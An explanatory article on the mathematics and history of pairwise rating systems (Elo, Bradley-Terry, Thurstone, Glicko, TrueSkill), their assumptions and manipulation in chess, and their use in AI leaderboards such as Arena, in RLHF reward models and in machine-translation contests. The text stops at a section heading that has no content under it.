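# How sports and chess rating systems came to train and rank AI models

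## How game results become a rating

A rating system uses the results of contests between two competitors to give each competitor a number, called a rating. The difference between two ratings predicts which competitor will win. The best-known example is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. The US chess federation has used it since 1960 and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) since 1970, and many other sports and online games have also adopted it. AI developers now use the same mathematics to rank and train models. They rank models on public leaderboards, the most prominent of which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, towards answers that people prefer.

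Leaderboard operators and model trainers face the same problem chess federations did. They have many results between pairs of competitors but no direct measurement of strength, and they need to rank everyone, including those who never met.

### Predicting a game and correcting the prediction

Suppose player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb. A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

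A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so E is A's chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. Players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5 each. After the game, A's new rating is

R′ = R + K(S − E)

where S is the score A actually made and K is a constant that sets how much one game can count.

When a player rated 1600 faces one rated 1400, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so the favourite's E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. FIDE sets K at 20 for most players rated under 2400. With that K, the favourite gains 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points by winning, loses 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 by losing, and loses 5.2 by drawing. If 0.76 is the right probability, the frequent small gains and rarer large losses leave the rating unchanged on average. If the favourite instead wins 85% of such games, the rating climbs by about 1.8 points a game at first and keeps rising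 until the gap fits the results.

The University at Buffalo's course page on chess data, *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), traces the 400 in the formula to the US chess federation's habit of dividing players into classes 200 points wide. Elo wanted an advantage of one class to mean a winning chance of about 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, which was rounded to 0.5, so 200 points became half the divisor and the divisor became 400. Because of the rounding, a one-class advantage gives 0.7597 instead of 0.75. FIDE (2023) describes the rating scale as "an arbitrary one" in its regulations. The curve was also a choice. Elo's own book used the bell curve of the normal distribution, while most current versions use the formula above, as Szczecinski (2026) points out in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*. At a gap of 200 points, the two curves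 agree to two decimal places.

Each federation chooses its own K, the number that scales how much a result changes a player's rating. FIDE gives newcomers a K of 40 and players who have reached 2400 a K of 10. The US federation calculates a new K for each player at each event. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives the formula as 800 divided by the sum of the games in the current event and an "effective" count of earlier games, which is capped at 50. A near-beginner with six effective games who enters a four-round event has a K of 80, and a veteran with fifty has a K of about 15. In the textbook version of the system, both players have the same K, so one gains what the other loses, but when a newcomer and a veteran have different Ks, the amounts differ.

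### The Bradley-Terry model and its fit

The Elo system is a rule for changing numbers after each game. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is a statement about probabilities and contains no updating rule at all. Each competitor i has a strength p_i, a positive number, and

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A competitor of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 in three games out of four. It is usually easier to work with the natural logarithm of the strength, θ = ln p, called the score. The formula then becomes

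P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

This is the Elo curve on another scale, with e in place of 10 and no division by 400. One unit of score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, so the 200-point gap in the chess example is 1.15 units. Leaderboards convert scores to the Elo scale at the end of the calculation. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) uses the formula 1500 + (400/ln 10)θ.

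Only differences between ratings affect predictions, so the number 1500 has no meaning by itself. Adding a thousand points to every rating would leave every expected score the same. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, classed the chess scale with the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, on which differences are meaningful but the zero point is a convention. A rating of 1500 in chess therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1500 on an AI leaderboard. An AI model's rating by itself also doesn't show whether its answers are good, only how often people preferred them to those of the other models on the list.

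Statisticians turn results into scores by finding the maximum likelihood fit, which is the set of scores that makes the recorded results as a whole most probable. Suppose A has won three games out of four against B. If A's chance of winning is P, the probability of that record is proportional to P³(1 − P), which is largest at P = 0.75. The fitted gap is then ln 3, or 191 Elo points. Suppose also that B has won three out of four against C, and that A and C have never played. The fit places A 382 points above C and predicts that A would win nine games in ten, because odds multiply in this model, and 3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1. This prediction comes entirely from the model, since there is no game between A and C to check it against.

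Now suppose A and C play four games and win two each. No set of scores can reproduce all three records. The most probable set puts A about 60 points above B, and B about 60 above C. It predicts that A beats C 67% of the time and B 58% of the time, while the actual figures are 50% and 75%. The fit does reproduce each player's total wins. A won five games out of eight, and the fitted probabilities for A's eight games add up to five.

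One finds the maximum by taking the logarithm of the probability of all the results and calculating how it changes as A's score changes. This rate of change is the sum of S − E, the actual result minus the predicted one, over all of A's games, and it is zero at the maximum. Elo's update uses the same S − E, one game at a time. Szczecinski shows that an Elo update is a single step of stochastic gradient ascent, a method that shifts the scores slightly in the direction that makes the latest result more probable. The match is exact only for the logistic curve used in the formulas above. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) describes the system in the same way and adds that the step size is fixed.

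An Elo rating never settles because the step never shrinks. Szczecinski's formulas imply that at K = 20, a player of constant skill needs roughly 70 to 100 games to get close to the right rating. After that, the rating still fluctuates around the right value with a standard deviation of about 42 points. Tripling K reduces the number of games needed but raises the standard deviation to about 72 points. On FIDE's list for March 2026, neighbours among the top twenty were less than 20 points apart, which Szczecinski considers too close to say with confidence who is best.

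Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, but the maximum likelihood fit does not. Suppose players A and B both start at 1500 with K = 20, and A wins the first ten games and loses the next ten. Elo puts A 68 points behind B, while the maximum likelihood fit rates them equally because it uses all the results at once. Dependence on order is useful to a chess federation, since A may well have become the weaker player. It is harder to defend for an AI model whose weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change between comparisons. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how far human and machine evaluators agree across languages, gives these unchanging weights as the reason order is irrelevant to language models.

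The operators of the public leaderboard now called Arena reached the same view after some months. A research group called LMSYS opened the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and at first used the Elo system. In December of that year LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post on the group's blog, reported that the ratings had varied considerably and that the group had steadied them by averaging across a thousand random reorderings of the votes. The group then replaced Elo with a Bradley-Terry fit for two reasons. It had the whole history of votes, so it didn't need a rule that players can apply game by game around the world, and most of the models were static, although the post warned that a company can alter a model it hosts without notice. The switch hardly changed the average ratings, but it improved the margins of error, which now widened for models with few votes, as they should. A tie counts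 as half a win and half a loss.

### Models as players, answers as players

On a leaderboard, each model is a player. In a battle on Arena, a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or marks a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* rules out votes from anyone who already knew them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. They fit Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, with one model's score set to zero as an anchor. The published scores look like chess ratings. In the table that LMSYS published in December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo led with 1217 and PPLX-7B-Online came last of sixteen with 1016. The 201-point gap is almost the same as in the chess example, so voters should prefer the leader's answer about three times in four. The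 second model, at 1153, should win about 41 battles in 100 against the leader. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the package that computes the leaderboard, can also rate players in other contests, and it comes with worked examples from professional basketball and from tournaments of the video game Super Smash Bros.

Preference training treats each answer as a player. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt with an answer and returns one score. Finally, the reward model scores answers written by the language model, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For each pair in the second step, training reduces −log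 P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. This quantity is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two units, and 2.13 if it trails by two. Training pushes the scores apart in proportion to 1 − P, which is Elo's S − E for a win.

A chess player has one entry in a rating table and plays many games, but an answer may appear in only one comparison. The reward model therefore computes the score from the answer's text, using a network whose parameters all answers share, so it can score answers that have never been compared. As in chess, only differences between scores matter. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would not change the training objective. The objective therefore does not determine how a score under one prompt compares with a score under another.

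Both uses also differ from chess in where the result comes from. Checkmate is a fact of the game, and any two spectators who know the rules will agree that it happened. In a battle between two language models, each model writes an answer, and a third party gives an opinion on which is better. That preference replaces the game score, S, in Elo's update. The third party may be a visitor to a website, a paid annotator, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that makes the choice in place of a person. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because it is hard to set a consistent grading rubric for so many different people. Elo would not have found the extension strange, since his book opens by calling the opinion poll the most common rating system of all.

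### What the formulas take for granted

Elo also warned that a rating formula nobody has derived step by step probably rests on "hidden assumptions", which may be false. With the derivation above, we can list these assumptions, five of which matter for using ratings in AI.

- One scale for everyone. A single number per player is enough to predict every pairing. Transitivity follows: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Example: a model that usually wins against the second on the list, which usually wins against the third, will usually win against the third as well.
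- Stationarity. The strengths, and the standard by which people judge them, stay the same while the data come in. Example: a model that wins 60% of its battles against a certain rival in March would win 60% against the same rival in June.
- Indifference to who meets whom. The choice of opponents does not push a rating up or down. Example: a 1600 player who meets only 1400 players for a year should finish with about the same rating as one who meets only 1800 players.
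- A common standard among judges. All votes express one shared preference plus random error. Example: if half the voters always want the short answer and half always want the long one, the fit treats them as a single voter who cannot decide.
- No strategic players. Nobody acts to change a rating other than by being better at what it is meant to measure. Example: a chess player who loses on purpose, to qualify for a weaker section with a cash prize, is a strategic player.

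Chess federations and leaderboard operators handle some of these in the calculation itself. For instance, Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows more battles for new and leading models, so some pairs are drawn more often than others. To compensate, Arena divides the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pair when it fits the ratings. A vote on a pair that comes up twice as often therefore counts half as much. According to the policy, this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are.

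## The record from chess, sport and statistics

Rating systems rested on these assumptions long before anyone used them for AI, and their designers wrote down several of the assumptions. The mathematics comes partly from chess tournaments and partly from psychology and food research, where each result was a person's opinion. Researchers were therefore using it to measure human preferences decades before AI developers did.

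### Thurstone's scale of crimes

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting or the seriousness of a crime. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he gave 266 students all 171 possible pairs of nineteen offences, which ranged from vagrancy to homicide. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and had to guess if the two seemed equal. For example, about 75% considered forgery worse than bootlegging.

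Turning such percentages into distances requires a theory of why the answers vary. Thurstone assumed that how serious an offence seems varies around an average, following a normal distribution, and that a person comparing two offences compares their momentary impressions of each. The farther apart the two averages are, the more people give the same answer, so the distance between the averages can be calculated from how the answers split.

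The general formula had too many unknowns to solve. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), set out five versions, or cases, which become simpler as they assume more. In the simplest, Case V, all items have the same spread of impressions, and the impression of one item does not affect the impression of the other. The distance between two items is then

S1 − S2 = √2 × σ × x

where σ is the common spread and x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed percentage. For 75%, x is 0.67, so the items are 0.95 spreads apart. Thurstone offered this version for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal spreads to be more useful. Elo's original chess curve is Case V with a spread of 200 points, so a 200-point lead makes x equal to 1/√2, or 0.71, and gives the 76% of the chess example.

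The crime scale reproduced most of the students' answers well. It predicted that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. A few predictions were off by 8 or 9 percentage points, and the scale also reversed the two most serious crimes. In the direct comparison, 56% of the students called homicide worse than rape, but the scale ranked rape first because the students had judged it more harshly against the other offences. Thurstone thought the reversal might be noise, which is possible. If opinion were evenly divided, a split at least that uneven among 266 people would occur about one time in twenty. A leaderboard can likewise rank a model above another that beats it head to head.

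Thurstone also acknowledged that he was assuming a common standard. His theory described one person judging the same pair hundreds of times, while his data came from 266 people who each judged it once. He called this "a weak point in the argument". In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he considered it safe to apply the theory to a group of judges only if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Two years later, in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, he wrote that anyone who has judges arrange landscape pictures by merit has "tacitly assumed" a single scale of excellence, however much the judges might object. He also did not think that a judge's answer could be right or wrong. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he wrote that the percentages count similar judgments, not correct ones.

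### Zermelo's chess tournaments

In 1928, Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician best known for his work on the foundations of set theory, took up the problem of ranking players in a chess tournament when some have played more games or faced stronger opponents. Total points can mislead in that case, though they give a fair ranking if every player meets every other equally often. Zermelo used what is now called the Bradley-Terry model, 24 years before Bradley and Terry did, and fitted it to the tournament's results by maximum likelihood.

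In *Introductory note to 1928*, the statistician Mark Glickman points out that Zermelo asserted the formula without arguing for it. In a balanced tournament, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their points, so the method changes the order only when the schedule is uneven.

Much of Zermelo's paper is about when a fit exists. A player who has won every game has no finite rating, since a higher one would always make the results more probable. Zermelo showed how to divide a tournament into groups that can be fitted separately, and he acknowledged that some groups can't be compared with each other. Lester Ford, who worked out part of the same theory independently in 1957, gave a simple condition for fitting all the players together. For every way of dividing them into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. A new AI model that has won every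 battle so far doesn't meet this condition.

Zermelo's model had no draws, but a footnote implied that they could be included by counting every game twice and treating a draw as one win and one loss. Glickman warns that this makes the ratings look more certain than they are, because the sample appears to be twice its real size. Arena counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, which gives the same ratings without doubling the sample.

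Zermelo tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924, which the mathematician and former world champion Emanuel Lasker had won. Lasker wrote to him in 1929 that nobody had applied probability theory to the problem before. Zermelo's paper had little influence for decades. Neither the leading researchers on paired comparisons in the 1950s nor Elo cited it, and Glickman thinks they may not have known about it. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) also describes the 1952 work as an independent rediscovery.

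### Bradley and Terry's pork roasts

Bradley and Terry were working on food. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traced his interest in the subject to sensory testing, in which people judge taste, smell, colour or sound. People find such judgments easier when they consider only a few samples at a time, and tasting many samples tires the senses. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) also quoted two food researchers who called a numerical scale, such as a score out of ten, a "rubber yardstick" unless tasters had more than one fixed standard for reference. They had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples' scores shrink when a third, better sample was added. Asking which of two samples is better avoids the need for a scale. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes for Arena for a similar reason.

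The small example in the 1952 paper compares roast pork from pigs fed different diets. *Pork Tasting Data* in R Documentation lists the diets as corn, corn with a peanut supplement, and corn with a large peanut supplement. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times, so each diet appeared in ten comparisons per judge. Bradley gives each diet's number of wins and its strength, with the strengths adding up to 1.

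| Diet | Wins, judge 1 | Wins, judge 2 | Strength, judge 1 | Strength, judge 2 | Strength, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The assumption that judges share a common standard failed in the example Bradley and Terry used to introduce their model. The diet that one judge liked least was the other's favourite. Fitting the model to both judges' results together makes the diets look much alike. If there were no real difference between the diets, differences as large as those in the combined fit would still arise more than half the time. But if the judges shared one standard, disagreement this large would arise less than 2% of the time. Bradley and Terry had a test that could detect this failure by checking whether fitting each judge separately explains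 the results much better than a shared fit.

Bradley considered it an advantage that researchers could combine judges' results even when the judges disagreed. Researchers could fit each judge's results separately, then add up the evidence from those fits to show that the samples differed. However, this method does not produce a single ranking, and it requires many comparisons from each judge. In the Arena data that Chiang and colleagues described, the average user had cast fewer than three votes.

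Bradley also checked whether one number per item was enough. Four items form six pairs, and a model without any structure can give each pair its own percentage, while the Bradley-Terry model has to account for all six with three independent numbers. In a taste test with 372 comparisons of four versions of a product, tasters had compared only five of the pairs. The model fitted those five about as well as one would expect if it were true. It also predicts that tasters would choose version 3 over version 4, the pair nobody had compared, about 62% of the time. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted food and consumer data well. When it did not, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, as a smoked cheese would among plain ones. People then judged that characteristic whenever it appeared, so a general scale of quality no longer described their choices.

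In 1953 Bradley showed that replacing the normal curve in Thurstone's theory with a very similar one produces the Bradley-Terry model. He credited a suggestion from the statistician R. A. Fisher. The two models give nearly the same results in practice. By 1982 Bradley also acknowledged that Zermelo had apparently proposed the model first.

AI developers borrowed only some of their mathematics from games. Elo's updating rule and the four-digit scale came from chess, but researchers were already fitting scores to people's choices between pairs of items, using crimes in 1927 and pork in 1952. Those choices resemble a vote between two chatbot answers more closely than a chess game does.

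### Elo's reform of chess ratings

Before Elo, the US chess federation used a numerical rating system designed by Kenneth Harkness, a tournament organiser, which it adopted in 1950. A player's new rating was the average rating of their opponents in a tournament, plus ten points for every percentage point scored above 50%, or minus ten for every point below. A player who scored 2½ out of 11 (22.7%) against opponents averaging 1850 would get a new rating of 1850 − 273 = 1577. The formula did not use the player's old rating, and it capped the new one at 500 points above the opponents' average, so a player rated 2400 who won every game against opponents averaging 1800 would drop to 2300.

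In 1959 Jerry Spann, the federation's president, put Elo in charge of a committee to review the system. Elo taught physics in Milwaukee and had won the Wisconsin championship eight times, according to FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*. He told Badger Chess (1982) that he recognised rating as "essentially a measurement problem". He kept the general features of the old scale to avoid confusing players, but defined the differences between ratings in terms of probability. After FIDE also adopted the system, Elo calculated FIDE's ratings himself until the mid-1980s, when the list had fewer than 2,000 players.

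The first international list could not use the updating rule because there were no earlier ratings to update. Elo gave every player the same starting rating, then estimated each player's rating from their percentage score and their opponents' average rating. He recalculated the opponents' averages from the new ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped changing. This method is close to the maximum likelihood fit that Arena later adopted. He illustrated the method with 342 games played between 1846 and 1862 by nine masters, most of whom had not played all the others. Paul Morphy was rated 143 points above the next player.

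Elo held that a rating system should be tested by how well it predicts scores, not just by whether it agrees with players' own opinions. His largest published test used 1,514 entries in the US Open tournaments of 1973 to 1975. Over twelve rounds, the scores differed from the predictions with a standard deviation of 1.65 points, slightly less than the theory allowed. About 69% fell within one standard deviation, close to the 68% expected from a normal curve. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence that the system treated all groups of players fairly. Elo later found from the same tournaments that it did not.

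Elo described the mathematics as "only an idealized model of an elusive reality". He compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork bobbing on water with a metre stick that is waving in the wind, because both the player and the opponents he is measured against change from day to day. The standard deviation of a rating is about 126 points after five games, 52 after thirty and 28 after a hundred. Elo wanted ratings to be treated as established only after at least thirty games, and those based on fewer to be marked with an asterisk. But new players were impatient to be listed, so federations published provisional ratings too.

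### Ratings that include their own uncertainty

An Elo rating by itself does not show whether it is based on five games or five hundred. Glickman designed the Glicko system in 1995 to correct this by giving each player a second number, the rating deviation (RD), which is the standard deviation of the system's estimate of the player's strength. For a player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50, the 95% confidence interval for strength is 1402 to 1598. An unrated player starts with an RD of 350.

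The RD falls when a player competes and grows during absence. After t rating periods without games,

RD = √(RD₀² + c²t), up to a maximum of 350

where c sets how fast knowledge of a player goes out of date. If an administrator thinks a typical RD of 50 should return to 350 after a hundred periods, c has to be 34.6. Ten periods of absence then raise the RD from 50 to 120.

The system also gives less weight to games against opponents whose strength is uncertain. The weight is

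g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD²/π²)

where q = ln 10/400 and RD is the opponent's. The expected score uses the Elo formula with the rating gap multiplied by g. This moves the prediction towards 0.5 when nobody knows how good the opponent is.

In Glickman's published example, a player rated 1500 with an RD of 200 plays three opponents in one rating period, beating the first and losing to the other two.

| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | Weight g | Expected score | Result | Effect on rating |
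|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | 0.996 | 0.639 | 1 | +47 |
| 1550 | 100 | 0.953 | 0.432 | 0 | −54 |
| 1700 | 300 | 0.724 | 0.303 | 0 | −29 |

Each game changes the rating by g(S − E) times a multiplier that takes the place of Elo's K. The multiplier is q/(1/RD² + 1/d²), where RD is now the player's own. The term 1/d² measures how much information the games give about the player, and equals q² times the sum of g²E(1 − E) over the games. Here d is about 232 and the multiplier is 132. The new rating is 1464, and the new RD is 1/√(1/RD² + 1/d²), or 151. If the player had started with an RD of 50, the multiplier would have been 14, and the same three results would have lowered the rating by less than 4 points.

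Glicko uses the same c for everyone, although some players are steadier than others. Glicko-2 therefore adds a third number, the volatility, which starts at about 0.06 and rises when a player's results are more erratic than expected from the rating and RD. A higher volatility makes the RD grow faster between periods, so the next results change the rating more. In the example above, the three results are unremarkable, so the volatility stays close to 0.06 and the new rating is again 1464. A constant, usually set between 0.3 and 1.2, limits how quickly the volatility can change. The chess site Lichess and several online games use Glicko-2, and the Australian Chess Federation uses a slightly modified version.

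Neither system could rate the individual members of a team, as Microsoft needed to do for its Xbox Live gaming service. Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research published TrueSkill in 2006 to solve this problem. TrueSkill represents what is known about each player's skill as a bell curve, with a default starting mean of 25 and standard deviation of 8.33. A player's performance in a game is their skill plus random variation, and a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. The team with the higher performance wins if the difference exceeds a set margin, and otherwise the game is a draw.

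After each game, the system uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of each player's skill, then replaces the exact answer with the nearest bell curve. If one newcomer beats another in a game where one match in ten is drawn, their means move from 25 to 29.4 and 20.6, and both standard deviations fall from 8.33 to 7.17. A draw leaves both means at 25 but reduces the standard deviations further, to 6.46, because a result within a narrow margin is strong evidence that the two players are close in skill. In a team game, each member's mean moves in proportion to the square of that member's standard deviation. The mean of a newcomer with a standard deviation of 8.33 therefore moves about seventeen times as far as that of a teammate with a standard deviation of 2.

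Rankings based on TrueSkill usually subtract three standard deviations from the mean of a player's estimated skill, so a newcomer starts at zero and can rise only by playing. Machine translation researchers later used TrueSkill to rank translation programs. Like Glicko, it relaxes the assumption of stationarity by allowing skill to change over time. But both systems still describe each player's strength with one number and assume transitivity.

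### When the whole pool drifts

A growing rating deviation (RD) accounts for a possible change in one player's strength, but not for a shift in the whole scale. Elo considered keeping the scale stable the administrator's "true challenge", because a rating of 1800 should represent about the same quality of chess from one decade to the next.

The problem arises because players with the same K exchange points without changing the total. Suppose a child enters at 1200, improves, and retires decades later at 1700. The child has taken 500 points out of the pool from opponents who may not have become any worse. If many players do this, everybody's rating sinks, even if their play has not changed. Elo called this deflation and thought young players were the main cause.

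Elo found evidence in the US Open tournaments. He divided 1,172 players with established ratings into groups and calculated the average number of points each group gained.

| Group | Players | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors rated under 1700 | 127 | +30.8 |
| Juniors rated over 1700 | 119 | +5.0 |
| Adults rated under 1700 | 365 | +7.8 |
| All adults | 926 | −3.4 |

If all the ratings had been right, each group's net gain would have been close to zero. But the juniors were stronger than their ratings, so the adults who played them lost points. Elo listed several remedies. An administrator can rate the newcomers in a tournament first and use those ratings to calculate everyone else's, give improving players a larger K, award bonus points for exceptional results, or return points to the opponents of someone who was clearly underrated. These remedies either add points to the pool or protect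 players who would otherwise lose points. Elo also recommended checking the pool regularly, for example by tracking the average rating of established players aged 25 to 40.

FIDE's ratings still drifted at the lower end. The federation started by rating masters and gradually lowered its minimum rating, which reached 1000 in 2012. Many new players, often children, joined at low ratings and improved quickly. Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician who analysed the results for FIDE, found that ratings below 2000 had become too low and too spread out, so the stronger player in a game scored less than the rating gap predicted. But researchers who used chess programs to judge the quality of players' moves found that masters' ratings had stayed roughly stable since the 1970s, although many players believed they had inflated.

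On March 1, 2024 FIDE applied Sonas's correction to every player rated below 2000:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

FIDE's correction in March 2024 raised a player at 1000 to 1400, the new minimum, and a player at 1900 to 1940. It also narrowed the gaps between players. An 1800 player had an expected score of 91% against a 1400 player before the correction. Afterwards the same two were rated 1880 and 1640, and the expected score was 80%. To keep the problem from returning, FIDE also changed the formula for newcomers. It now adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to a newcomer's first results, which raises most low initial ratings. A player whom the correction moved from 1500 to 1700 had not improved, so a graph of chess ratings that runs through March 2024 mixes changes in skill with a change in the scale.

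### Players who act on the rating

Elo expected people to try to raise ratings without playing better chess. He thought bribery was rare and worried more about officials. He wrote that pressure to delay the decline of older players or speed up the rise of juniors was "never-ending" and often came from influential people with good intentions. FIDE rated a game only after its qualification committee had found the report genuine, but even a genuine game can distort a rating.

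The best-known case is Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence for murder in Virginia and organised chess in the prison. He played a great many rated games, nearly all against other inmates, and by 1996 had a rating of about 2700, the second highest in the US federation. That rating put him among the world's elite, though he did not play at that level. Critics accused him of arranging for new inmates to gain high ratings and then lose to him. Bloodgood denied it and said he had warned the federation that this could happen in a closed group. Whether or not he cheated, the system could not detect that his rating was too high, because when a group plays almost no games against outsiders, nothing ties its ratings to everyone else's.

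The US federation changed its rules after the affair. Under its current rules, a player can gain at most 50 points per match, 100 points in 180 days and 200 points in three years from matches against a single opponent. Players who meet the same opponent more than twice in an event get no bonus points. These limits make it slower to gain points by exploiting a small group, but only games with outsiders can show whether the group's ratings are right.

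Strong players can also choose their games to reach a qualifying rating. One place in the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship, went to the player with the highest rating on the January list alone. In December 2023 organisers in Chartres hastily arranged matches for Alireza Firouzja against lower-rated grandmasters so that he could overtake Wesley So. He did not gain enough points from them, so he entered an open tournament in Rouen, won all seven games and took the place.

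For the next cycle, FIDE used the average of six monthly lists and required at least 40 games. Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, reached 40 games in 2025 partly by playing in small American events against far weaker opponents. FIDE's rules treated any rating gap of more than 400 points as 400, which gave the stronger player an expected score of 0.92 in its table. With a K of 10, every win against a much weaker player added 0.8 points to the winner's rating, even if the real chance of losing was close to zero. FIDE removed this limit for players rated 2650 or higher from October 2025. Beating someone rated more than 735 points lower now adds nothing to such a player's rating.

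Other players lose on purpose to lower their ratings, so that they can compete for cash prizes in sections restricted to weaker players. This is called sandbagging. To limit it, the US federation sets a rating floor by subtracting 200 from a player's highest established rating and rounding down to the nearest hundred, so a player who once reached 1941 can't fall below 1700. Winning a large prize in a restricted section raises a player's floor enough to bar them from that section. But because of the floor, an older player whose strength has declined may stay overrated and give opponents undeserved points.

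Glicko-2 can reward players for losing on purpose, even when all they want is a high rating. Aram Ebtekar and Paul Liu showed in 2021 that a player can raise their volatility by deliberately losing and producing erratic results, which makes later rating changes larger. The player then returns to full strength, gains more from each win, and can end up with a higher rating than honest play would have produced. Ebtekar and Liu called this "volatility farming". Glicko-2 uses volatility to follow players whose skill is really changing, but it can't distinguish them from players who are pretending. Ebtekar and Liu proposed Elo-MMR, a system for contests with many participants, and proved that a player in it can never raise their rating by doing worse.

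## The record from machine learning

AI researchers began applying game ratings to their own systems in the 2010s. Their papers and blog posts show which of the five assumptions they knew they were making, which they wanted as features, and which they did not mention.

### Translation contests

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which became a conference in 2016, holds a yearly contest in which programs translate the same news articles and people judge the results. In the early 2010s, each judge saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and five programs' translations, and ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers split each ranking into ten pairwise results. They kept only which program had beaten which, so a first-place program's win over the fifth-place one counted the same as its win over the second-place one.

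At first the organisers ranked the programs by counting these results. Until 2011 a program's score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied. In 2012 and 2013 they ignored ties, calculated each program's share of wins against each rival, and averaged the shares. This is a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, objected that counting ignores the strength of the opposition, so a program could rank high because it happened to draw weak rivals. This problem had already affected the contest before 2012, when the organisers entered the human reference translations as if they were programs, to check that judges were consistent. Programs that were compared with the human translations more often ranked lower. The objection applies less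 to the Borda count, which weights every rival equally, however often the two programs were compared.

Sakaguchi and colleagues proposed using TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for Xbox Live, and the translation contest used it for its official rankings from 2014. TrueSkill gives recent games more weight because video game players improve, but a translation program doesn't change during a contest. The researchers therefore turned off the parameter that lets skill drift, by setting it to zero, and adjusted another to make the order of the judgments matter less. They explicitly stated their assumption that skill stays constant, nine years before Arena's operators did.

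They also wanted some pairs to meet more often than others. Comparing the best program with the worst wastes a judge's time, since the outcome is predictable. They made the chance of drawing a given opponent proportional to e^(−gap), where the gap is the difference in estimated skill. A program is therefore 2.7 times as likely to meet an equal as a rival one unit away, and the best and worst programs in a contest are often one to two units apart. Early matches covered all pairs about evenly, while the last fifth were mostly between programs close in estimated skill. Uneven pairing can distort a simple count, so it is safe only if the model corrects properly for the strength of opponents, and that correction assumes one scale for everyone.

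To test the method, Sakaguchi and colleagues used judgments from the 2013 contest in ten language pairs. They fitted each ranking method to some of the judgments and used it to predict 2,000 others as better, worse or tied. After 400 comparisons, TrueSkill predicted 47.9% correctly and the Borda count 46.5%. After 6,400, the figures were 49.5% and 48.7%. Always predicting the most common verdict for each pair of programs would have been right only 52.5% of the time. Giving each program a single number therefore lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. The rest of the error came from differences between sentences and between judges, which no ranking of programs can predict.

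The judges disagreed a great deal. In *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) measured agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement between two judges who saw the same pair of translations averaged 0.36, and a judge's agreement with their own earlier choice on the same pair was 0.53. TrueSkill treats all of this disagreement as random variation. If two groups of judges had wanted different things from a translation, the ratings would have averaged their preferences without showing that there were two groups.

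Many of the judges were also competitors. In 2016 each team had to contribute a hundred batches of judgments for every program it entered, and people from 33 research groups took part. Developers' judgments were more consistent than those of paid crowdworkers, so Sakaguchi and colleagues had hoped that a more efficient method would let the contest rely on developers alone. They did not discuss whether developers might recognise and favour their own programs, though the organisers hid the programs' names and shuffled the order.

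### Why the contest gave up game ratings

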